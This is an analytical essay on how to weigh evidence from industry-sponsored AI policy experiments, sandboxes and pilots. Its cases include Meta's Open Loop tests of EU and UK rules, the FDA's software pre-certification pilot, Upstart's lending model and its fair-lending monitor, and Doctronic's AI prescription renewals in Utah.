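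Andrade and Kontschieder's first recommendation is to "focus on procedure instead of prescription", where prescription means a fixed list of high-risk sectors or uses, like the one in the White Paper. They write that a step-by-step procedure "will do a better job" of helping companies assess risks, and they urge the Commission to avoid its own "inflexible" approach. But no company in the experiment tried a prescriptive rule. The organisers could have given the same companies the Commission's two-part definition and checked which risks it missed, how long it took to apply and whether different people reached the same answer.

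Without that comparison, the result is almost no evidence about which approach is better. Suppose that start-ups would call a procedure workable 90% of the time whether it was better or worse than a list. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so an official who learned that the start-ups had found the procedure workable should be no more confident than before that it is better than a list.

Some details of the experiment bear on the choice, but they support both sides. Reface identified a risk that people would use its app to make misleading videos. A face-swapping app falls outside the sectors that the Commission had given as examples, so a list of those sectors would have missed it, which supports Facebook's view. But companies left to follow a procedure overlooked many effects on people until the playbook gave them a list of values and harms. Andrade and Kontschieder themselves ask lawmakers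 to define the relevant risks as specifically as possible. A list of harms to consider is different from a list of regulated sectors, but it is a step towards prescription.

Their second recommendation is that a company's risk assessment should determine which legal duties apply to it, such as human oversight or a duty to explain decisions. This would only work if companies could reliably tell high risks from low ones. Most of the start-ups never tried to, and Andrade and Kontschieder acknowledge that they did not gather enough information on whether companies could. They blame the wording of the prototype law, which did not explicitly require such a judgement. The clearer wording they propose may well solve the problem, but they did not test it in the experiment.

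The experiment also could not test the main objection to self-assessment, which is that a company may play down a risk if admitting it would delay a product. The organisers had promised not to judge the participants' products, and the answers were not going to a regulator, so the start-ups risked nothing by being frank. A company that had to consult a regulator about every serious risk it couldn't remove would have a reason to identify fewer such risks.

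The design gives much better support to the finding that guidance helps, because the same companies worked first without the playbook and then with it. Nobody independent judged whether the changes would improve the assessments, and the companies might have thought of some new risks anyway with another week to reflect. But several of them linked a particular new risk to a particular item in the playbook, which extra time alone would not explain. The finding is credible even though it suited Facebook, which had proposed combining a short law with detailed guidance.

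Andrade and Kontschieder also deserve credit for their openness. They list four limitations: few participants, little time, no enforcement, and no companies beyond the start-up or scale-up stage. They suggest that regulators join future tests to try out enforcement. They also published the prototype law and the playbook under a licence that allows reuse, so a regulator or university could repeat the experiment and test a prescriptive rule alongside the prototype law. They don't list the lack of a comparator or Facebook's interest in the answer as limitations, although the introduction describes Facebook's proposal at length.

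### Meta and Britain's competition principles

Four years later, Open Loop tested a text that Meta had not written. The text was the final set of principles for foundation models, published in April 2024 by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Foundation models are large general-purpose AI systems on which companies build other products. The principles include access to data and computing power, choice between suppliers and fair dealing. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* page presents them as a way to reduce three risks to competition.

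Meta makes foundation models, so it had a stake in how the CMA would use the principles. The CMA had also voiced concern about more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*.

*Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) reports the results of an Open Loop programme that Meta "created and designed" and carried out with Accenture, a consulting firm. In September and October 2024, 14 organisations, including start-ups, large companies and public bodies, completed a 20-question survey and gave hour-long interviews. Most of them used foundation models or built products on them. Outside experts commented on the research plan and the draft recommendations, and CMA officials joined a discussion with the participants.

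Five of the 14 participants had little or no knowledge of the principles, and none knew them well. Participants found most of the principles clear but did not know how to act on them. Only two thought they could align their business with the access principle, and four with the fair dealing principle. Several could not tell whether the access principle was meant for companies like theirs or for model developers. These findings are useful to the CMA, and Meta had no obvious reason to want them.

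Other questions were more closely related to Meta's business. At the time, Meta let anyone download its Llama models, while some rivals kept their best models closed. In the survey, participants compared open-source models with closed ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Open models scored higher for transparency and accountability (4.4 against 3.2) and for ease of development (4.1 against 3.6). Open and closed models scored almost the same on security and privacy (4.3 against 4.2), and participants considered open models slightly harder to staff and integrate.

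Open Loop recommends that the CMA encourage companies to adopt open-source models and that future AI laws support these models. However, only one participating organisation (7%) reported any experience with fully open models. The survey counted downloadable models separately, so more participants may have used models such as Llama. Even so, the scores are opinions, and some participants may have rated models they had never used.

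Meta stood to gain from the recommendation. In July 2025, it put $1 million into a scheme to bring engineers into the British government to build tools with open-source models such as Llama, according to MLex's *Meta funds AI engineer program to help UK government build public-service tools* (2025). The recommendation may still be right, since the CMA had already said in its principles that open-source models can make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

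Participants felt strongly that the principles needed more specific guidance and enforcement, especially on transparency and on making different services work together. Many also worried that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. The matching recommendation is for the CMA to issue "flexible, iterative guidance", including on how it would choose between its powers, but it doesn't call for any enforcement. Another recommendation is for the CMA to speed up its reviews of partnerships, which are the deals that had worried it.

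The table sets out who made each decision in the two experiments.

| Decision | Impact assessments, 2020 | Competition principles, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Facebook and Considerati, following Facebook's proposal to the Commission | Meta |
| Text of the rule | Facebook, Considerati and other Open Loop members | The CMA |
| Comparator | None for the law; for the playbook, the same task without it | None for the principles; a survey comparison of open and closed models |
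| Measures | Facebook and Considerati | Meta and Accenture, with advice from outside experts |
| Analysis | Andrade and Kontschieder, with Considerati | Open Loop's three named authors, with Accenture staff |
| Recommendations | Andrade and Kontschieder | The same three authors, after comments from outside experts |
| Publication | Open Loop | Open Loop |

Meta had less control in Britain, because the CMA wrote the text and outside experts saw the recommendations before publication. But Meta still chose what to ask. The survey could show that companies found the principles vague, but not whether Meta and its main rivals were following them, which would matter more to competition. Open Loop's list of limitations includes the small sample, the short period and the participants' possible wish to present themselves well, but it does not mention that Meta competes in the market under study.

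### Influence over the agenda

Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider. A sponsored experiment can influence the agenda even if all its findings are accurate. An official who receives a detailed study of self-assessment, but nothing comparable on public registers or prior approval, may treat self-assessment as the practical option simply because someone has tried it.

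Experts on American AI policy regard agenda-setting as a common form of industry influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society in early 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and the management of information in nine. The interviewers had shown each expert a table of possible channels, which may have raised these numbers. They also did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the results leave out the industry's view.

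Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy had reached that point, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was rules that were too weak, such as a system that relied entirely on industry to regulate itself. Facebook's proposal was stricter than that, since the law would require assessments and regulators could penalise companies that did them badly.

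In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 ways companies can capture regulation and identify 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and knowledge were among the most common types. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation, and Facebook used a version of this argument against prior approval in 2020. The argument may still be correct in a given case. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study describes capture but does not measure how much of it there is. Their count also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

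Neither study examined whether policy experiments change what governments do, and this is hard to establish from outside. A month after Meta's report on the British principles, two officials from the CMA and the data protection regulator published *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025), on how existing law supports both open and closed models. The CMA had favoured a mix of the two since before the programme began, so the timing alone does not show that Meta's report influenced the paper.

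### What companies know about rules

Companies can reasonably reply that they know where rules fail in practice. Governments often pass laws without trying them out, and without Facebook's money there might have been no test of impact assessments in 2020. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, because regulators need companies' technical knowledge.

The prototype law in the 2020 experiment required companies to check, before launch, whether their training data was representative. NAIX, which makes software that removes personal details from documents, pointed out that this is hard to judge when nobody knows the true population. Another participant noted that a proper check might require a test in real use, which the law would not allow until the check was complete. Lawyers drafting the rule could easily have missed this, and it is a valid criticism no matter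 who paid for the experiment.

An official should therefore take such reports seriously, particularly when a company can name the clause that caused the trouble and explain why.

But companies mostly know how a rule affects companies. In 2020, the start-ups were good at finding faults in their own systems but much worse at seeing how those systems might affect other people. Feedzai was an exception, recognising that its fraud software could wrongly deny someone a bank account, and that this might happen more often to people of a certain age or from a certain area. Only companies tested the prototype law, although its purpose was to protect people harmed in this way. Those people could have told the organisers whether they ever learned the reason for the decision and whether they managed to get it changed.

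## Which firms took part and whom they represent

To take part in a policy experiment, a firm has to hear about it, decide to apply, and win a place. Each step can change the result, because whatever helps a firm get through, such as good contacts, spare staff or confidence in its product, may also affect how well it copes with a rule.

Suppose the sponsors of the first report on the official's desk announced their trial at a trade association's conference. Small firms outside the association would probably not have heard of it. Among the firms that did, those that could spare a lawyer and those that already disliked the draft rule would have been more likely to apply. The consultancy might then have rejected firms with very simple products, even if most of the industry sells such products.

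Sometimes very few applicants reach the testing stage. In 2020, a network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each applicant had to meet the criteria of every country it wanted to operate in. The law professor Hilary Allen (2025) reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* that the network received 38 applications, nine firms passed the assessment, and two went on to live tests. Those two firms may have had the best products or just the most patience, so regulators can learn little from them about the other 36.

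### Open Loop's test of the EU AI Act

In June and July 2022, Meta's Open Loop programme worked with the governments of Estonia and Malta to test parts of the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021. Over three weeks, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions and held discussions on a closed online platform, according to Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

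The organisers looked for companies that did business in the EU and developed AI products the Act might cover. They recruited most by personal invitation but also accepted companies that applied through Open Loop's website or social media. Andrade and Zarra do not say how many companies declined. At least two participants, Evo and NAIX, had also taken part in Open Loop's 2020 experiment.

In return, companies could attend talks by Meta's AI researchers, and Open Loop featured the companies on its website. Some that continued to the programme's second phase would also receive advertising credits on Meta's platforms. These rewards did not depend on the companies' answers and were probably too small to change many opinions. But they would appeal most to companies that wanted publicity or a good relationship with Meta, so they may have affected who joined.

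Of the 53 companies, 16 had fewer than ten employees and another 26 had fewer than 50. Only seven were medium-sized and four were large. About half of the participants had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation. The group was therefore better suited to testing whether newcomers could understand the draft than to estimating how a large software company would cope. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that the findings may not represent medium and large companies.

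They also warn that "there may be a certain bias in the answers given", because they had recruited only AI companies, which the Act would probably regulate. The draft Act had separate duties for "providers", who develop AI systems, and "users", such as an employer that screens applicants with software it has bought. Only one of the 49 respondents described itself as just a user. An official who relied on a similar sample for the hiring rule would hear from the firms that sell screening software, but not from the employers that buy it or the applicants it rejects.

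However, some participants may have been biased in favor of regulation. Five of the companies sold AI governance tools, and two participants were law firms. A demanding law could bring such businesses more customers.

### From the answers to the headline

The questions covered six articles of the draft, with a "bonus activity" on sandboxes. Participants were confident about some requirements and not about others:

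- **Purpose of the system.** 77% of respondents agreed that they could describe what their AI system was for, as the draft required.
- **Roles.** 45% disagreed that there is always a clear distinction between a provider and a user.
- **Documentation.** About half understood how much detail they would have to give about the way they had developed their system.
- **Data.** Most thought they could use relevant and representative data, but they considered it unrealistic to require data that was "complete" and "free of errors".
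- **Sandboxes.** Almost all were willing to join one.

The result on sandboxes came from participants who had selected themselves a second time, since the organisers offered this bonus activity to those interested in the subject. Participation also varied between the main activities. The question about data received 53 responses, but some questions about technical documentation received only 39. Those who didn't answer the documentation questions may have been busy, or they may have found the documentation too difficult to discuss. If it was too difficult, the answers make the requirements look easier than they were.

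Andrade and Zarra concluded that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible, and that the provisions could help companies build trustworthy AI, though some requirements might hinder the uptake of AI in Europe. The main finding is somewhat more credible because it did not obviously suit Meta, which would have had to comply with the Act. But it reflects what 53 mostly young companies expected they could do. Few of them had been through anything like the full procedure, and companies that found the draft hopeless may have ignored the invitation.

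Meta's publicity had a different emphasis. In a 2023 blog post, *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, Andrade and Zarra led with six recommendations for changing the Act and left out the finding that most participants considered the provisions clear and feasible. They also wrote that European businesses had "identified" the recommendations. In the full report, they had said that they formulated the recommendations themselves, "tentatively", from the participants' answers.

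Successive accounts of the participants' view of one proposal became more favourable. The organisers had shown them softer wording from the European Parliament, which would require data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". In the detailed results, respondents were divided on whether Parliament's changes improved the draft. The discussion of those results calls the new wording an improvement that "still falls short of the mark". The executive summary mentions only the improvement, and the blog post says that participants "encourage" the approach. The companies had mainly agreed on the problem, but someone who read only the post would think they had also agreed on a solution.

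### Did the experiment change the law?

Open Loop later stated on its programme page, also called *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that many of its key recommendations "were incorporated into the consolidated AI Act of 2024". It lists clearer definitions, implementation guidance, risk-based duties and sandboxes. But the draft that the companies tested already had sandboxes and stricter duties for high-risk systems, so Open Loop may have encouraged lawmakers to keep or improve these features but did not introduce them.

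The softer wording on data also came before the experiment, in which Open Loop put its questions to the companies in June and July 2022. On 3 March 2022, Eva Maydell, who was leading the industry committee's work on the Act, proposed that companies use their "best-efforts" to ensure good data. She argued in the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) that a dataset entirely free of errors "is not feasible". On 20 April, the two lead committees released a draft that used the phrase "to the best extent possible". The European Parliament (2022) explained in a statement about that draft that error-free data should be an objective rather than a precise requirement.

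The final Act uses the phrase "to the best extent possible", but Parliament had published that wording two months before the companies gave their answers, so it could not have come from them. The companies' comments might still have helped the wording survive the later negotiations. Andrade and Zarra thank Maydell as one of the programme's partners and observers, so at least one influential lawmaker knew of the work. To show that the work had an effect, Open Loop would need further evidence, such as negotiators' documents that cite the report or officials who say it changed their minds.

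Other groups saw their own ideas in the same texts. In May 2022, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties announced that Parliament's draft had embraced many of its key amendments (ICCL (2022), *European Parliament embraces ICCL recommendations on the Artificial Intelligence Act*). Another 123 civil society organisations had published nine recommendations in November 2021, and a joint statement on AlgorithmWatch's website listed which of the nine the draft had met and which it had not. Almost every group will find something it asked for in a long law that borrows from many proposals. The resemblance is therefore about as likely whether or not a particular group had any influence, so it is weak evidence of influence.

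An unusual proposal would be a better test of Open Loop's influence. For instance, Andrade and Zarra suggested that the Act could define when a provider and a user who build a system together become "co-providers". Open Loop would have had a stronger claim to have influenced the Act if the final text had included that term, but the Act has no such category.

### Why early participants can mislead

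*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) compares the first volunteers for an American energy-saving programme with those who joined later, which researchers can rarely do. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for reducing it. By February 2013, 58 electricity companies had tried the letters in 111 trials covering 8.6 million households.

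Each trial randomly assigned households to receive letters or not, so the difference in electricity use between the two groups gave a reliable estimate of the effect at that site. Few households opted out. Allcott then used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101.

The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites, but by an average of 1.26% at the later ones. Allcott used the first ten sites to predict the later average, and tried two standard ways to adjust for differences between the households, such as their type of heating. One barely changed the prediction, which was still 0.41 percentage points too high, or roughly a third of the true average. The other made it worse, at 0.66 points too high, or roughly half the true average. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million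 to $920 million.

Allcott found several reasons for the drop:

- Electricity companies often started with their heaviest users, who had more to save, and added other customers later.
- Companies in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly.
- Companies owned by investors tended to wait for results from elsewhere, and the letters had less effect on their customers.

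Early sites can be unusually favourable even if nobody chose them to mislead. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 electricity companies to get their first ten, starting with personal contacts and companies that seemed likely to be interested. Allcott considers it sensible to begin with the customers who will respond best, but it is a mistake to assume that everyone else will respond the same way.

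In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear the main artery in the neck was relatively effective. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterward, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part, and some of their patients might have done better with drugs.

The bias can also go the other way. Allcott points out that organisations willing to test a new programme may already have other good ones, so the new one adds little. In the official's case, a firm that already checks its hiring software carefully would spend little to follow the draft rule, but the rule would also prevent few errors there. A trial with such firms would underestimate both the cost of the rule and its benefit. Energy letters are very different from AI law, so the official can't use Allcott's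 figures to correct the results of an AI trial, but the figures do show that results from even ten well-run trials can be wrong for everyone else.

### Nine companies and a new way to regulate software

A regulator can have the same problem when it chooses the participants itself. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started a pilot for medical software. The agency normally reviews individual products, but wanted to know whether it could assess a company's general practices once and then review its products more quickly. This approach was meant for companies with a strong record of quality.

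The pilot had nine participants. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains this number by citing American law, which generally requires an agency to obtain approval before it collects the same information from ten or more people or organisations. The FDA also limited formal use of the new approach to the route to market for new types of device. As a result, it had few products to study and could not test the approach on "a broad sample of devices".

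The FDA planned for staff to prepare mock applications using the new approach and compare them with the ordinary review, which would still decide whether a product could go on sale. But the first company assessments had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. Participants volunteered extra information, which was hard to combine because each company worked differently.

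In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law. It had learned a good deal about how companies develop software and still thought that company assessments could shorten some reviews, but they could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. The FDA asked for new legal powers before going further.

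A regulator has to try an assessment on both careful and careless companies to find out whether it can tell them apart. The FDA's pilot had only nine volunteers with good reputations, so it could show that careful companies pass, but not how often a careless one would. The FDA also noticed that any new product category it created through the pilot would apply to similar devices from other manufacturers, which means evidence from nine companies would have set terms for companies that had never taken part.

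### Firms that stay out of sandboxes

Allen argues that regulatory sandboxes systematically miss two kinds of firm: those that have designed their products to comply with existing law and so do not need a sandbox, and those that claim the law does not apply to them. A regulator who studies only sandbox participants therefore has no direct evidence about either kind.

An experiment that tests how hard it is to comply with a draft rule on hiring software can miss two kinds of firms that matter to regulators. If several firms already sell software that meets the rule, they are the best evidence that firms can comply, but they have little reason to join. Another firm might claim that the rule does not cover it because its software only sorts applications and leaves every decision to the employer. That firm will not volunteer, though it may pose the greatest risk to applicants.

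Allen's first point applies less to the EU's AI sandboxes than to sandboxes that waive rules, because a company that intends to comply with the AI Act may still join for advice and protection from fines. The second point applies fully, since a company that denies the Act covers it would weaken its case by applying. Allen also complains that regulators often have few established criteria for choosing among applicants. The EU's published criteria should help with this, but the sandboxes will still lack firms that never apply.

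Even so, Allen accepts that a skewed sample can teach regulators something valuable. She objects to the assumption that they need a sandbox to learn it, because they could also talk to firms informally or through an advice service.

### What volunteers reveal about everyone else

A high success rate among volunteers may be weak evidence of how other firms would cope. Suppose the hiring rule would apply to 1,000 firms, and 50 of them volunteer for a trial. If 45 of the 50 cope with the rule, the sponsor can accurately report a 90% success rate, but the trial hasn't tested the other 950 firms.

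The official wants to know how many of the 1,000 firms would cope. The trial showed that 45 would and five would not, but it did not test the other 950. Without further assumptions, the total could be anywhere from 45 firms (4.5%), if none of the others would cope, to 995 (99.5%), if all of them would. If half of them would, the total would be 520, or 52%.

In general, the share of all firms that would cope is

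*v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

where *v* is the share that volunteered, *a* is the success rate among volunteers and *b* is the success rate among the rest. The trial measures *a*. When *v* is small, the answer depends almost entirely on *b*. Recruiting more volunteers helps only slowly: if 20% of firms took part and 90% of them coped, the range would still be 18% to 98%.

Information about the firms that stayed away helps much more. The table gives some examples, all with the original 50 volunteers.

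| What the official learns about the other 950 firms | Share of all firms that would cope |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% to 99.5% |
| 30% already do equivalent work under another law | 33% to 99.5% |
| 30% already do equivalent work, and 10% lack records they would need | 33% to 90% |
| In a random sample of 100, all take the test and 60 cope | About 52% to 71% |
| In a random sample of 100, only 50 take the test and 30 of them cope | 33% to 80.5%, before allowing for chance |

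In each of the last two rows, 60% of the firms tested succeeded, but in the last row half of the firms refused to take part, and they may have done so because they expected to fail. A regulator with the power to require answers could avoid much of this uncertainty. Otherwise, it could phone the firms that refused and ask why, and a few facts about their staff and existing records would rule out the most extreme possibilities.

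An official can also narrow the range by assuming that volunteers are at least as capable as other firms, which would cap the total at 90%. Allen's compliant firms show how that assumption could fail, since some of the most capable firms may have stayed away. Adjusting for size or industry is also common and worth trying, but Allcott's study is a reason not to rely on it, because firms of the same size can differ in unrecorded ways.

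The same calculation can be applied to missing answers within an experiment. In Open Loop's programme, about half of 40 respondents understood how much detail the documentation required. If each respondent represented one company, about 20 of the 53 participating companies understood and 13 did not answer. The true share among participants could therefore range from about 38%, if none of those 13 understood, to 62%, if all of them did. Applying the result to other companies would add further uncertainty.

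### When one volunteer is enough

The range of firms matters when an official wants to know how many firms would cope with a rule. For other questions, a single unrepresentative firm can be enough. For example, if a rule is supposed to work for every firm and one firm tries seriously to comply but fails, the rule has a problem, provided that the rule caused the failure and not the firm.

An official can check some of the companies' arguments without knowing how many companies agree with them or who invited those companies. For example, Open Loop's participants objected to the requirement for error-free data because real datasets always have errors. That would be just as true for companies that had refused the invitation, and Maydell had reached the same conclusion months earlier without the experiment. Wayve, which works on transport, added that data may be complete for one use of a system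 but not for another.

Participants found a smaller defect in the rules on documentation. For AI that forms part of a product, the draft rules required photographs or illustrations of the product's external features and internal layout. The language services company Translated, whose software displays scores on a screen, could not tell what this meant for software. One such comment justifies rewriting the clause or adding an example, even if the other 52 companies understood it.

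Success can also be informative when it comes from a firm that the official expected to struggle. If a five-person company with no lawyer can complete the documentation properly in a week, a 500-person company with a similar product probably can too. The larger company might still have more systems to document, so its total cost could be higher.

The official should therefore ask the consultancy behind the first report how many firms it invited, how many refused and why, and what the participants received in return. If it cannot answer, "unworkable" describes only the experience of the twelve firms. But if one of those firms identifies a requirement that contradicts another, or that depends on records no employer keeps, the official should fix the draft regardless of how the firm joined the trial.

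## Who measured the results of sandboxes and pilots

The second report on the official's desk relies on the absence of serious complaints during a four-month trial of hiring software. Someone at the company had to log each complaint and decide whether it was serious, so the official needs to find out who did this.

Numbers from sandboxes and pilots usually start in one of four places:

- Company logs record what a product did, such as how many applicants it rejected. They can be precise and complete, but the company decides what to log and how to classify it.
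- Participants' opinions come from surveys and interviews. People know whether they liked a product, but often can't tell whether it made the right decision about them.
- A regulator's records include inspections, complaints and the reports that companies have to file. Officials may have gathered the facts themselves or simply received them.
- An independent evaluator collects new data or re-examines the company's. This is worth most when the evaluator can see the raw records and choose the tests.

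Organisations often publish numbers they did not measure themselves, so a figure on a government website may be a company's own count. Regulators should find out who recorded each event, who classified it, who did the calculation, and whether anyone else has repeated it.

### Upstart's 27% gain

Upstart runs an American lending platform that uses AI to predict whether applicants will repay, based on their education and employment as well as ordinary credit records. In September 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gave Upstart a no-action letter, in which an agency agrees not to act against a company over specified legal matters. In return, Upstart agreed to test how its model affected borrowers and send the CFPB the results.

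The CFPB published highlights about 22 months later in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower in relative terms, so a rate of 20% would fall to 16.8%. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan.

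Upstart produced these figures in three steps:

1. It took the people who had applied through its own platform.
2. It compared its model's decisions on them with those of a hypothetical model, which used only traditional credit data and no machine learning.
3. It calculated the differences in approvals and interest rates, for all applicants and for each group.

Upstart also tested whether the traditional model discriminated. The CFPB said it had not replicated the simulations and was not endorsing the company.

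What Upstart's model is compared with matters as much here as the comparison treatment does in drug trials. A weaker hypothetical model would make Upstart's gain look larger, and Upstart's rivals may have used better models than that one. Upstart's applicants may also have been unusual, for instance because banks had already turned many of them down.

### What critics and an independent monitor found

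The first outside check tested only one part of the model. In *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, described entering fictional borrowers into Upstart's public rate-check tool and changing only their school. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University's Las Cruces campus, where nearly 59% of students are Latino, would have paid at least $1,724 more.

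Since nothing else about the borrowers changed, this is good evidence that the choice of school affected the price. But a handful of fictional borrowers can't show how often real applicants paid more, or whether Black applicants as a group did worse. Upstart disputed the findings.

Talks between the two sides led to a much more thorough check. In December 2020, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, required the monitor to consult all the parties but let it choose the tests.

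The monitor compared approvals using the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate for a protected group divided by the rate for a comparison group. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.80. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to matter. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of its four reports, reported a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in all three quarters covered. Women and, in early 2022, Hispanic applicants also had lower approval rates, but their ratios did not fall below 0.90.

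These findings are compatible with Upstart's 2019 tests, which showed no disparities that needed further analysis, because Upstart compared its model with a traditional one, while the monitor compared Black and white applicants under the same model. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, and an AI model raises both rates by a quarter, to 50% and 40%. Both groups gain, but the Black approval rate is still 0.80 times the white rate, so Upstart's comparison would show no new problem while the monitor's would show a large gap.

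Other results were better for Upstart. In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not rule out that combinations of variables acted as proxies inside the model. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold.

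The monitor's work does not settle whether the critics were right about schools, because the monitor tested a different model from the one used to quote a price to the fictional Howard graduate. Before the tests began, Upstart had stopped grouping schools by their students' average entrance-test scores and had changed how it treated schools that mainly serve minorities.

The monitor also compared Upstart's AI model with fairer versions of it, which Upstart's 2019 figures had not done. It found one that would probably have worked and would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis. The monitor and Upstart then disagreed about how accurate a fairer model has to be. Because a model's accuracy can't be measured exactly, the monitor was willing to accept an alternative whose accuracy fell within the existing model's likely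 range. Upstart preferred to measure the difference between the two models directly, and argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, acknowledged that a court might use a stricter test than the firm's. But it warned that lenders may rarely or never adopt fairer models if those models must always be exactly as accurate as the old ones. Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one, which the monitor had no power to impose.

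Even the monitor relied on Upstart for some of its numbers. It analysed approval gaps for two quarters of 2021 itself, using Upstart's data, but took the gaps for early 2022 from Upstart's reporting so it could spend time on other work.

By then, the CFPB was no longer supervising the model under a no-action letter. A second letter, issued in November 2020, had required Upstart to give notice of significant changes. In April 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB needed time to examine them, and Upstart asked it to end the letter instead, which it did in June. Banking Dive noted that a month earlier the CFPB had said its no-action letter and sandbox policies had "proved to be ineffective".

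### Where Upstart's figures held up

Later research supports Upstart's main claim, that its model widened access to credit. *Invisible Primes*, by Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, compared the platform's actual decisions with those of the traditional model used for reporting to regulators, and found that the traditional model would have been 70% more likely to reject applicants. This can describe the same change as a 27% rise in approvals. Both figures would be correct if the AI model rejected about 23% of applicants and the traditional model about 40%.

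The study is not fully independent, because Di Maggio and colleagues listed Upstart as Carmichael's employer when they presented it. Like the 2019 figures, it also used a traditional model from regulatory reporting for comparison, so it can't show whether that model was a fair choice.

But the researchers also looked at what happened to the borrowers, and found that those who gained most seldom defaulted, despite their low credit scores and short credit histories. This is stronger evidence than the simulated approvals, because whether someone repays a loan does not depend on which traditional model a researcher picks. In the version of *Invisible Primes* published in *Management Science*, the platform approved 15% to 30% of the low-score applicants whom traditional models rejected, and offered them lower rates.

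The official can therefore put a fair amount of trust in the claim that Upstart's model helped many people get credit. The 2019 figures were much weaker evidence that its approvals were fair, because they didn't show the gap between Black and white applicants or whether a fairer AI model was possible.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service that operates in the state's sandbox under a "regulatory mitigation agreement". It covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a health blog article. The AI can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

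The evidence before the launch came largely from the company. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a study that Doctronic released in July 2025, in which the AI matched human clinicians' diagnoses in four out of five urgent-care cases and their treatment plans in 99%. The results impressed the state's Department of Commerce. But Medical Economics (2026) reports that they came from 500 urgent-care cases, not prescription renewals. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

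The pilot was designed to give the AI more independence in stages. At first, physicians would check renewals before they reached the pharmacy, and in a later stage they would check them afterwards. Accounts differ on how many cases physicians would review. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a first phase of 250 patients and a second of 1,000, with physicians reviewing every decision in both. Nonalgorithmic applies those numbers to requests within each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only a 10% sample in the second phase.

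An official would need to know which account is right. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 renewals. A full review gives physicians the chance to find all 20. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of them on average, and none about one time in eight.

### How 91% became 97%

Doctronic has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors. Fierce Healthcare explains how the company's data from the first five months led to that figure:

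1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and a Doctronic physician reviewed each recommendation.
2. The physician agreed 91% of the time.
3. When the first physician did not approve the renewal and asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case.
4. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The second physicians reviewed only cases where the first had not agreed, so their opinions could raise the agreement figure but never lower it. If two physicians had instead reviewed every case and each had independently objected to 9%, both would have approved only about 83%. Doctors disagree with one another, so some of the first physicians' objections may have been mistaken, but the 91% figure is easier to interpret.

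The AI did not recommend renewal in the remaining 28% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical escalations (referrals to a doctor) and called the other 31% overly cautious. Unnecessary caution takes up patients' time but is usually safer than a wrong approval. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the early agreement figures will describe only the earlier version.

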